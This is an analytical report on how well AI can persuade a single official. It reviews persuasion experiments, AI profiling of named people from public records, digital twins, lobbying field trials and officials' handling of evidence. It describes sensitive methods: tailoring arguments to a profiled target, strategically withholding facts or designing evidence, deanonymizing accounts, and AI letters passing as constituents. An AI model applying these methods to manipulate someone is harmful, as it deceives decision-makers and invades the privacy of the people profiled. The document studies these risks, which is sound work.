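In terms of the earlier tailoring model, the game makes both *t* and *r* large. The designers drew the targets' values and gaps in knowledge at random, so an argument that persuaded one target would often fail with another. In the revealed version, the persuader learned exactly which target it faced. By contrast, a persuader can infer little from a person's age and party about whether that person has heard that proposal C reduces safety.

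Relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the *Levers* gain was only 0.43 points even when the information included people's own reasons. The experiments also differ in how well saying everything works. On a familiar political issue, a long list of claims can partly replace knowing the target, but in MindGames some facts defeat the persuader's own case. The persuader therefore has to know which facts the target lacks and which ones to leave out.

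The executive needs the dossier most when he doesn't want the director to examine the full accounts. If the accounts support the purchase, he can attach them all and let her find what matters to her. But if they show that a smaller purchase would serve the company better, he has to know what she hasn't yet seen.

The executive would also have to infer the target's beliefs and values correctly from public records, whereas Moore and colleagues gave the persuader the correct ones in the first two experiments.

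### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of MindGames on a model newer than o3, but researchers have tested later models on related tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs without speaking to them. For example, a model could send a character out of the room before moving an object, so that the character would still believe the object was in its old place. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting. All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. The characters had no hidden preferences to discover, so the experiment resembles the revealed version of MindGames.

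*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of what someone else doesn't know, a skill o3 seemed to lack. Two copies of a model, each playing a different profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded when at least one copy knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless the instructions told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the 13 other models did badly when only one copy knew or neither did, often because they treated private knowledge as shared. For the best models, the gap in performance between hidden and revealed mental states has probably narrowed, but nobody has measured by how much in persuasion.

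*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on real people, but it doesn't compare persuaders who know what the target knows and wants with persuaders who don't. GPT-5 argued with people about various claims and changed their views, even on decisions from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. In one analysis, 44 people shifted by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and another 40 people shifted by about 44 points. Because each person heard the case for only one claim, the experiment can't show whether the first group was hard to persuade in general or had heard the wrong argument. A dossier on them would help only if they had heard the wrong argument.

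The same researchers tried using AI models as stand-ins for human targets. Repeating that a claim was true or false persuaded ordinary stand-ins more than GPT-5's arguments did, so an executive who tests memos on a simulated director could easily choose the less persuasive memo.

### An official with staff and rival advisers

Targets in MindGames had no outside help, and they couldn't look up missing facts because the proposals were fictional. The simulated target was coded to treat everything the persuader said as true and to ignore what the persuader left out. On-screen instructions advised human targets to listen to the other player when choosing, which is close to the opposite of what an official's staff would advise. Wariness can make people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that disclosing a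 chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

Moore and colleagues suspect that humans may be better than o3 at persuading people who examine arguments closely, though they haven't tested this. In their first experiment, the target was a program that examined arguments perfectly. Rhetoric had no effect on it, so the persuader had to find the right facts. Knowing what the target knew and wanted helped o3 most clearly against this program. This suggests that careful reasoning may not protect an official who reasons only from facts that one interested party supplies.

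A rival adviser protects the target. In the worked example, a colleague moves her from A to B by mentioning that B speeds up development and raises public trust, without needing to know anything about her mind. The three directors who oppose the purchase have read the same papers and have good reason to mention what the executive leaves out.

Even when nobody else knows the missing fact, staff can help by asking why it is missing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises a standard argument from economics. If the listener knows that the speaker has the information and could prove it at no cost, she should treat silence as bad news. Every speaker except the one with the worst news then does better by disclosing. The argument fails when she can't tell whether the speaker has the information. If the executive's memo omits how many of the rival's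 customers would stay after a sale, the director can't be sure whether the executive is hiding a bad number or never collected one.

People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. According to *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), buyers in experiments often fail to see that a seller who withholds information probably has something to hide. A laboratory study it cites, by Jin and colleagues, found this even when buyers and sellers swapped roles. Professional staff may do better, but these experiments didn't test them.

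Even a listener who makes no mistakes can lose out if someone else controls what she learns. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, build on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory in which the persuader chooses in advance how the evidence will be produced. Suppose the director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the purchase is sound and will approve it if her estimate reaches 50 percent. The executive commissions a review and promises to show her the result. A perfectly accurate review would win her approval 30 percent of the time. He instead designs one that, as she knows, passes every sound purchase and three in seven unsound ones. It passes the purchase 60 percent of the time, twice as often as an accurate review would. Half of those passes are correct, so a pass raises her estimate to exactly 50 percent and she approves.

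Cheng and You found that stronger models gained more from this kind of strategic disclosure and that training brought a small Llama model close to much larger ones. But their targets were also AI models, so the results provide little evidence about how people would respond.

The director's opponents could commission a stricter review, but that isn't always possible outside a boardroom. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers can't judge the quality of AI systems, cites evidence that independent verification and mandatory disclosure partly correct the problem, but that sellers respond by delaying bad news, burying it or making it harder to understand. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release may depend on tests that only its developer has run. Her staff can ask for the missing results, but a rival adviser who has never seen them can't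 supply them. An insider at that developer would know all nine facts while she would know five, so he would have the persuader's position in MindGames even with an ordinary public model.

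## How accurately AI can profile a named person

In MindGames, the persuader received a correct account of what the target knew and wanted. The chief executive has only the director's record, so his model has to infer the rest. It may list her votes, shareholdings and contacts correctly but get her positions wrong, or describe her positions well but get her personality wrong. Even if it gets all of this right, it may be unable to predict which of ten drafts would move her most. In the tailoring model, *r*, the correlation between predicted and true fit, measures only this last ability.

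### Facts and private attributes

Models are most accurate when they report facts about a person. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that profiles named people from public sources, and more than 90 percent of the facts it reported were correct. At that rate, a dossier of 200 facts could still contain nearly 20 errors, and the executive wouldn't know which facts were wrong. The percentage also doesn't account for facts the system failed to find.

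Models can also infer facts that a person never stated. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to guess eight attributes, including income, occupation and place of birth, from invented users' posts. All three were right 87 to 89 percent of the time. With 208 real Reddit users, the paper's own method got age and sex right in 84.6 percent of cases. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. The director's age and profession are probably in the company's annual report, so these results matter mainly as evidence that models use indirect clues.

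A dossier may also include what someone published under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that a system linking pseudonymous accounts found up to 68 percent of the true matches, while 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. An incorrect match would add a stranger's opinions to the dossier.

Some of the material can be bought from data brokers, which the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee Minority (2026) describes as companies that sell personal information from commercial, government and other public sources, typically without the person's knowledge. Brokers can use machine learning to combine fragments into one profile, for example by linking a device to a home address, according to meeting material from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026). On 1 September 2026, Politico reported on demonstrations to members of Congress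 of AI searching commercial databases. Such demonstrations can make people vividly aware of their own exposure, but the results have to be checked against the facts to establish how often they are right.

### Positions and votes

If the director has stated a position in print, an AI can find it mostly by searching. Predicting whether she will act on it is harder. The best evidence on such predictions comes from courts and parliaments, where votes are public.

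*DRAssist* (2025) reports that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83 percent of individual votes on the US Supreme Court. Their method used only the justices' past votes and the votes of the other eight justices in the same case, without a language model or any information about the case's subject. The court decides many cases unanimously, which makes votes easier to predict. Kreutner and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate the votes of European Parliament members and scored 0.793 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed votes and false predictions, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Members mostly vote with their political group, so a high score may not require much knowledge of the individual.

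These averages probably overstate how well anyone could predict a pivotal member. Most votes in such datasets are easy to predict because loyal members cast them on familiar questions. A persuader is interested in the director because her past votes and allegiances don't settle what she will do this time. Knowing the other votes was very useful for predicting Supreme Court votes, but it would barely help the executive when the other six votes split three to three.

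### Personality traits

Most research on inferring personality uses the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers compare a model's scores with those from a questionnaire the person filled in.

Personality estimates that AI models make from social media posts match questionnaire scores only weakly. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians. Even after the researchers averaged the estimates across both models and both years, the correlations with the questionnaire ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of posts and other written text, which found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 and about 0.25 to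 0.40. At a correlation of 0.3, a model that places someone in the more open half of the population is right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the trait, which was much higher than their correlation with the questionnaire scores of the people they described. An executive who asks a second model to check the first may therefore get the same mistake from both. However, the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and errors in its scores lower the correlation between models and people however good the models are.

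AI profiles people more accurately from more personal material. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had models score personality from people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched people's self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by others usually do. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports a similar result for symptoms of mental disorder. The models' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 typically for ratings by people who know the person. So a model with access to a diary can rate someone roughly as accurately as a friend or clinician can, at least on these measures. These results may not extend to material such as a director's committee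 minutes, which are not much like a diary.

Models trained on the task produce the highest correlations. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, among them firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and students. Asking GPT-5 mini for trait scores without training it on the task gave weak results. After training on four fifths of the interviews, GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness on the remaining fifth, in the better of two training runs. Part of this accuracy could come from recognizing which group a person belonged to, such as firefighters or students, if the groups' average scores differed. To train such a model, an executive would also need questionnaire scores from a few hundred directors.

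Even a perfectly accurate personality score wouldn't show which facts would persuade someone. An executive who knows that a director is highly conscientious can guess that she will probably read the accounts, but not whether the debt ratio or a rival's customer list would do more to change her mind.

### Why groups are easier than individuals

A model can predict a group's answers almost perfectly with almost no information about its individual members. Suppose that 60 of 100 former auditors favour a certain kind of takeover and 40 oppose it. A model given only this split assigns 60 favourable answers and 40 unfavourable ones at random. Its forecast for the group is exactly right, but its answer for any particular auditor is correct with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. Guessing "in favour" every time would be correct for 60 percent of them.

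Good results for groups should therefore not impress the executive, who needs to know about one auditor. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted opinion survey results closely without using interviews or individual training records. On average, about 6 percent of the simulated answers would have to change for their distribution to match the real one. A campaign could use such a forecast, but it would be equally accurate whichever side the auditor was on.

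### Predicting one person's answers

A *digital twin* is a language model instructed to answer as a particular real person, based on information about that person. The most thorough test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys, a personality questionnaire and economic games with real money. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each person, without showing the model the answers it has to predict. The researchers also asked participants the same questions again two weeks later, because a model can't be expected to match people's answers more closely than they match their own.

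| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error in economic games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

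Participants changed their answers to about a fifth of the survey questions within two weeks, which sets a practical limit on how accurate any profile can be. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85 percent, which is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. That ratio overstates how well the model does. On the current numbers, the best simulation would score 92 percent, and giving everybody the most common answer would score 75 percent. A better measure is how far the model gets from the accuracy of the most common answer towards the participants' own consistency. A model given demographic facts covers about a twentieth of that distance, one given the interview covers half, and one given both the interview and the surveys covers two thirds.

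That is real knowledge of individuals, and much more than age and party provide. The study's correlation of 0.86 for personality is less impressive than a comparison with the 0.18 to 0.31 from Facebook suggests. A model given only demographic facts reached 0.73, although its average error was no smaller than if it had given everyone the average profile. This is probably because a model can raise its correlation by predicting high scores on the traits where people in general score high. The errors in the table are the safer guide, and by that measure the interview and surveys covered about half the distance.

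In the economic games, where participants had to decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, the extra information did not improve the predictions. People's own choices were fairly stable over two weeks, so they could in principle be predicted, but the model tended to expect choices closer to the ones that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without revealing how they act on them under different incentives. The same problem may arise in predicting a vote on a takeover, which also involves incentives.

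Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested twins on questions further from the material they had seen. The twins were based mainly on GPT-4.1, and each was given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. People and their twins took part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The average correlation between their answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts. Accuracy, measured by how close the answers were on each scale, was 0.748 for the full twins and 0.746 for the demographic ones. Random answers scored 0.629, so both scores are less impressive than they look.

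Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate for any one person, which matters when there is a single target. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts answer 3 for both, while twins with full information answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers ranks the two people correctly, but each answer is still off by one point. The ranking would help someone choosing which of two directors to approach, but the executive has already chosen his director, and his prediction about her would be no more accurate than before.

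Newer models can explain only part of the gap between the two studies. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got from any configuration was 0.23. The kind of question probably explains more of the gap. The General Social Survey, which supplied the questions in the study by Park and colleagues, covers religion, politics and family, and so did the interviews. The researchers estimated that the interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Profiles seem to work when the record covers related subjects and to fail when the person faces an unfamiliar situation. The director's column on debt is closely related to the question before the board, but she has never voted on this purchase.

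### From answers to reactions

All of these tests measure how well AI predicts what a person thinks or does, not how much a given argument would sway that person. Nobody can see how the director would have voted without the memo, so there is no good estimate of *r* for real decision-makers.

A model could predict people's positions very accurately and still have a low *r*. Suppose it forecasts the director's support for the purchase after each of the ten drafts, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If support varies between directors with a standard deviation of 25 points, forecasts and true support would correlate at 0.93, which is better than any result in the studies above. But the fit between draft and reader has a standard deviation of only 3 points even in the tailoring model's most favourable case, much smaller than that of the errors. If the errors for different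 drafts are unrelated, *r* is about 0.29, and choosing the draft with the highest forecast gains 1.3 points. Both figures could be higher if part of the error is the same for all ten forecasts, because that part doesn't change their ranking.

Simulations also predict the size of effects poorly. Park and colleagues had simulated participants repeat five social science experiments that their real counterparts had taken part in. The best simulations overestimated the effects by a factor of 4.9 at the median, although their estimates were generally larger for experiments with larger real effects (a correlation of 0.92, from only five experiments). If a simulated director moves by 10 points after reading a memo, the real one might move by 2. These were average effects across a thousand people, so they don't show whether the simulations could predict which individuals would respond.

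### Assessing leaders from a distance

Long before language models existed, governments wanted profiles of people they couldn't interview. The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed a method that scores leaders on seven traits, such as need for power, distrust of others and conceptual complexity, by counting certain kinds of words in what they say. A leader who often uses words like "possibly" scores higher on complexity than one who prefers "absolutely". *Assessing Leadership Style* (2003) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between Hermann's profiles of 21 leaders and ratings by people who had dealt with or observed them.

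That is far above the figures for Facebook posts, but it measures agreement with other people's impressions, and both the observers and the person doing the coding may be influenced by the leader's public reputation. A questionnaire at least records the target's own account. Agreeing about a leader's style is also not the same as knowing which argument would change the leader's mind.

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded a profiling unit at the CIA, wrote fuller portraits that drew on a leader's life history. His unit profiled Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat for President Carter before the Camp David negotiations of 1978. Carter valued the profiles, and the talks succeeded, but they might have succeeded anyway. In December 1990, after Iraq had occupied Kuwait, Post told Congress that Saddam Hussein was a calculating politician who would not fight to the end if he had a way out, but would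 be dangerous if cornered. Saddam stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove him out. The profile fit that outcome, but it would have fit a withdrawal equally well, because its prediction depended on whether Saddam thought he had a way out. Profiles of this kind are hard to prove wrong, so their track record is hard to judge. The profiles that the Chinese company GoLaxy compiled on American politicians also call for caution, because their existence is not evidence that they are accurate.

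### What a public record reveals and hides

Public figures leave much longer records than the participants in these studies, but length alone may add little accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Eleven years of the director's speeches may mostly repeat what the first two years revealed. Her votes may add more, and the digital twins had no comparable data. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, a group that includes most directors. Park and colleagues, who used richer material and a newer model, found little such advantage.

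Other features of public life make a record misleading. Staff write many officials' speeches, so a model that scores a minister's style may be profiling the speechwriter. Hermann preferred spontaneous interview answers to prepared speeches for this reason. A legislator may take a position to please voters or to gain something in a negotiation, and a company secretary decides how a director's remarks appear in the minutes. A model that treats these records as sincere will describe a public persona. Peng and colleagues' survey participants had no comparable reason to perform, but even they were harder to imitate on political questions and on questions where people might want to give a respectable answer.

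The persona can still be useful to the executive. The director may feel bound by what she has said in public, whatever she privately thinks, and an argument that lets her stay consistent with her column would then persuade her as if she believed what she wrote. But if she wrote the column mainly to please its readers, an argument based on it won't address what matters to her when she decides.

An insider's stronger model seems to matter less here than better data. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, on other participants' answers to the target questions, and it matched 75.2 percent of answers, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did without such training. Decision trees, a much older technique, reached 72.6 percent using the survey data alone. No one has comparable training data on company directors or regulators. But an insider at an AI developer might have the target's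 own conversations with the company's assistant, if its privacy controls failed to keep the insider out. Those conversations are closer to the diaries that produced the better personality scores. A regulator who thinks through a difficult case with a chatbot reveals which arguments she finds hard to answer, which she would never do in a speech.

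## Field experiments on legislators and other officials

The director knows that the executive wants her vote, however accurately his model profiles her, and few participants in the experiments on the public had such a good reason to discount what they heard. Legislators, mayors and their staff deal with interested parties every week, and researchers have run randomized trials on them, often during the officials' normal work. These trials measure how much good information influences officials and how much that depends on who delivers it. They can't show what a dossier adds, because almost none of them used AI or tailored the information to the official.

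### Lobbyists who changed nothing measurable

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. The lobbyists were a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, the in-house lobbyist of a private college, and the president of a state association of colleges and universities. All three had strong relationships in the legislature. They lobbied on real bills and budget items that mattered to them, but the researchers randomly chose who would receive the lobbyists' information.

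The first experiment covered 81 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills to benefit veterans. A veteran met face to face with 22 of the 24 legislators on his list and briefed each on four bills that the researchers had drawn at random. The researchers then recorded which members cosponsored the bills, a common way to signal support in that house.

The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where the researchers counted tweets. In the second and third, the college lobbyist emailed about 210 legislators asking them to tweet in support of two education programmes. For one programme, picked at random, each legislator also received a one-page research report. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the report from that of the request. In the fourth, the association's president emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100.

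| Experiment | Support without the information | Support with it | Estimated effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Briefing in person, cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| 2. Report by email, tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| 3. Report by email and post, tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| 4. Email compared with no contact, tweets | 0% | 0% | 0 (nobody tweeted) |

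These experiments were too small to detect modest effects. An experiment has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error. By that rule, the first could easily have missed a gain of just under 6 points, and the next two could have missed gains of 4 or 5. The results are somewhat more informative, since the confidence intervals extend only to gains of about 3, 1 and 2 points, respectively. But so few legislators tweeted in the second experiment that a gain of 1.3 points would have been an increase of nearly half. Its estimate is based on three tweets with the report and six without it.

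The exclusion of some legislators may limit what these experiments show about persuading a single decision-maker more than the sample sizes do. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders regardless of the random assignment, so the researchers had to exclude them. The fourth experiment excluded the leaders of both chambers and of key committees. Three of the four experiments therefore provide evidence only about rank-and-file legislators, not about the leaders a lobbyist most needs to reach.

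All four also came late, after the bills' content was largely settled. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are still drafting. They also offer a more general reason to expect small effects. Party whips, donors, newspapers, voters and dozens of lobbyists all press legislators to take positions, and these pressures can't all have large, independent effects on the same decision, so a legislator has to ignore most of them most of the time.

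Like the executive, these lobbyists knew their subject and the people they were lobbying, and in the first experiment they got meetings with them. Still, a sound memo that was the same for everyone produced no detectable gain.

### The same information from someone else

In the first experiment, another group received the same information from one of the legislature's own staffers, who worked for its Veterans' Caucus. He met with 25 of the 29 legislators in this group. They cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can influence legislators, but they are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

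That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. By chance, two popular bills came up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this puts his effect at 4.0 points (interval −2.1 to 10.1). He led the veteran by about 5 points, with an interval of about −2 to 13 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Better support comes from the previous year, when the same staffer gave similar briefings in the same legislature and raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. On average, nearly 10 percent of members there cosponsored a veterans' bill.

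*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) brings together three studies of how legislators learn about bills. Briefings raised support on average by reducing legislators' uncertainty, and they worked best on bills that a legislator's ideology already favoured. This suggests that a briefing would help the executive if the director leans towards the purchase and hesitates only because she lacks facts, but would help much less if she leans against it.

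Zelizer also studied *cues*, the signals that legislators take from colleagues when deciding what to support. Cues determined a far greater share of positions than earlier research had suggested, and a cue and a briefing together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is field evidence for something like a persuasion cascade. An executive who can't persuade the undecided director may do better through a colleague the director respects, and a tailored memo would then have to persuade that colleague.

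The setting of a meeting may matter as much as who delivers the message. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that a lobbying firm carried out in a US state legislature. The firm lobbied some legislators in social settings and others in their offices, and did not contact the rest. Those lobbied in social settings expressed public support for the client's policy more often than either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the gain at 12 percentage points and describe the social meeting as a dinner with the legislator's staff. Their own experiments would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

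A dinner gives a lobbyist more time than an office appointment, a more relaxed listener and perhaps a guest who feels obliged to the host, any of which could explain the gain. The result also deserves some caution because *Social Lobbying* lists K Street Consulting, a lobbying firm, among its authors' affiliations, and such firms sell the service the study found effective. The interest group's ideological allies were the most likely to respond, according to a summary in Climate Advocacy Lab's *Audience*, so the method, like Zelizer's briefings, seems to have worked best on people who were already close to agreeing.

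### Letters from voters, real and artificial

Legislators seem to respond more to people who can vote for them. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post on messaging campaigns, describes two experiments in which volunteers wrote to randomly chosen state legislators. The messages raised the share of favourable votes by 20 percentage points in one experiment and 12 in the other. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment, by Yan, in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

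If a message works because it appears to come from a voter, a language model can try to write like one. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested this in 2020 and described the results in a Brookings article, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and education. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, wrote more letters using these as examples. The researchers then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, and counted the replies.

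Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human-written letters and 15.4 percent of the model's, according to the website Causes. The two rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. The model did slightly better on education, though that difference could be due to chance, and worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, by at most 4 percentage points. Some letters were recognizably fake. One came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and at least one legislator noticed.

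A reply shows that an office believed a letter was genuine, but not that the letter changed anyone's position. This experiment therefore tested whether AI could pass as a constituent, which is only a first step towards persuasion. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, and mistakes like Rebecca Johnson's should now be rare.

Automated letters may also lose influence once officials expect them. In 2017, an organised campaign and one college student sent the US Federal Communications Commission more than 15 million automated comments about internet regulation. The agency could spot them because only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments it received were unique. A language model can make every comment different. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to respond by discounting written messages and relying more on polls and town meetings. A legislator who no longer trusts her mail would probably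 also listen more to people she knows, which would favour persuaders who can already get a meeting.

### Getting a hearing and changing a mind

Access is getting a decision-maker's attention, and persuasion is changing what she thinks once she gives it. The two are easy to confuse because people with a lot of influence can usually do both. Kalla and Broockman measured only access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

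In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The members of Congress all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend. The emails called them "local campaign donors" in 64 offices chosen at random and "local constituents" in the other 127. The emails did not claim that anyone had given to that particular member of Congress, and the requests were otherwise identical.

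| Most senior person at the meeting | "Constituents" | "Donors" | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether a meeting took place but a large effect on who attended. A member of Congress or chief of staff attended for 8 of the 64 offices in the donor group and 3 of the 127 in the other group. Because these numbers are small, the size of the advantage is uncertain, though its existence is fairly clear.

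It is unknown whether the meetings changed any minds. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and several offices that cosponsored it had never answered the request for a meeting. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that little can be learned about persuasion from numbers this low.

Their results still give a sense of how much access matters. Donors were 3.4 times as likely as constituents to meet someone senior. To match donors through better arguments alone, constituents would have to succeed 3.4 times as often as donors do in the senior meetings they did get. By comparison, AI moved the public's opinions about 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did. Shifts in opinion and successful meetings are different measures, but better arguments seem unlikely to close a gap of that size.

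Access alone does not guarantee influence, however. The veteran in the southern legislature got nearly all the meetings he sought but had no detectable effect. The executive can already reach the director, so his problem is closer to the veteran's than to that of CREDO's constituents.

### How officials weigh evidence

Other experiments involve no lobbyist and test what officials do with information from a source with no obvious stake. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments in Brazil, run with the National Confederation of Municipalities.

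In the first experiment, 764 mayors and other municipal officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn the result of a real study of such a programme and revise their estimate. On average, they moved about a third of the way from their first estimate to the study's result. In Bayesian terms, they gave their prior belief about twice the weight of the new study, which suggests they were fairly open-minded. About a quarter did not change their estimate, although rounding may have hidden some small changes.

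The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not as much as they should have. By one calculation, they gave a large Colombian study 1.8 times as much weight, relative to prior belief, as a small Jamaican one, when a Bayesian would have given it about 11 times as much. Someone who wants to mislead an official could therefore use a small study that happens to have a striking result. The officials showed no sign of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already believes.

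The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 37.9 percent came. The presenter explained the research and showed a sample letter. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and estimated that attendance had raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points. Tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, gave almost the same answers.

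This experiment resembles the one-target case in that a Brazilian mayor has considerable personal power over local policy. Informing one person could change what a whole town did, and the change was still visible more than a year later. But the mayors were easy to persuade, because reminder letters have advantages that a debt-funded takeover lacks. They cost little, bring in money and meet little opposition, and the sample letter made them easier to introduce.

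The success in Brazil is also closer to the failures in America when the effects are measured the same way. Camp and colleagues estimated the effect on every legislator the lobbyist was supposed to reach, while the 10.3-point gain in Brazil applies only to mayors who attended. Averaged over all invited mayors, the gain is roughly 4 points. The upper end of the interval for the veteran's briefings is almost 3 points.

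Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people revise their beliefs. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers, mostly government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, made up 21 percent of the sample, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme and said how sure they were. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, with narrow, wide or no margins of error, and gave a new estimate.

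Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants overall revised their expectations more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this second bias was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that someone with both biases who read six typical studies would expect an effect about 9 percent too large and be much too sure of it. They found no significant difference in either bias between policymakers, practitioners and researchers.

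If directors also prefer good news, the executive has an advantage over his opponents, because he is offering a profitable purchase and they are warning against it. But Hjort and colleagues tested Brazilian officials for this preference and did not find it, so the executive shouldn't count on directors having it.

Officials are less open-minded when a subject divides them politically. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* describes experiments on 954 city councillors. In one, councillors used invented figures on parent satisfaction to judge which of two schools did better. The figures worked out to 84 percent for one school and 75 percent for the other. Some councillors saw the schools labelled "public" and "private", and others saw only "A" and "B". With the political labels, councillors tended to misread the figures when the right answer conflicted with their views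 on privatisation. The pattern was the same for road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery.

Councillors' prior attitudes influenced their answers more as the amount of evidence grew, although the researchers had expected more evidence to force them to accept an unwelcome answer. This casts doubt on whether AI can persuade officials as it persuades the public, because its advantage with the public seems to come largely from the number of claims it makes. A long list of facts might give a committed opponent more to misread. But the councillors were reading tables of numbers that nobody explained to them, whereas a chatbot can point out a mistake and answer objections. Such corrections may still meet resistance, since *Biased by Design?*, an article on related research, reports that politicians resisted efforts to reduce their biases more than voters did.

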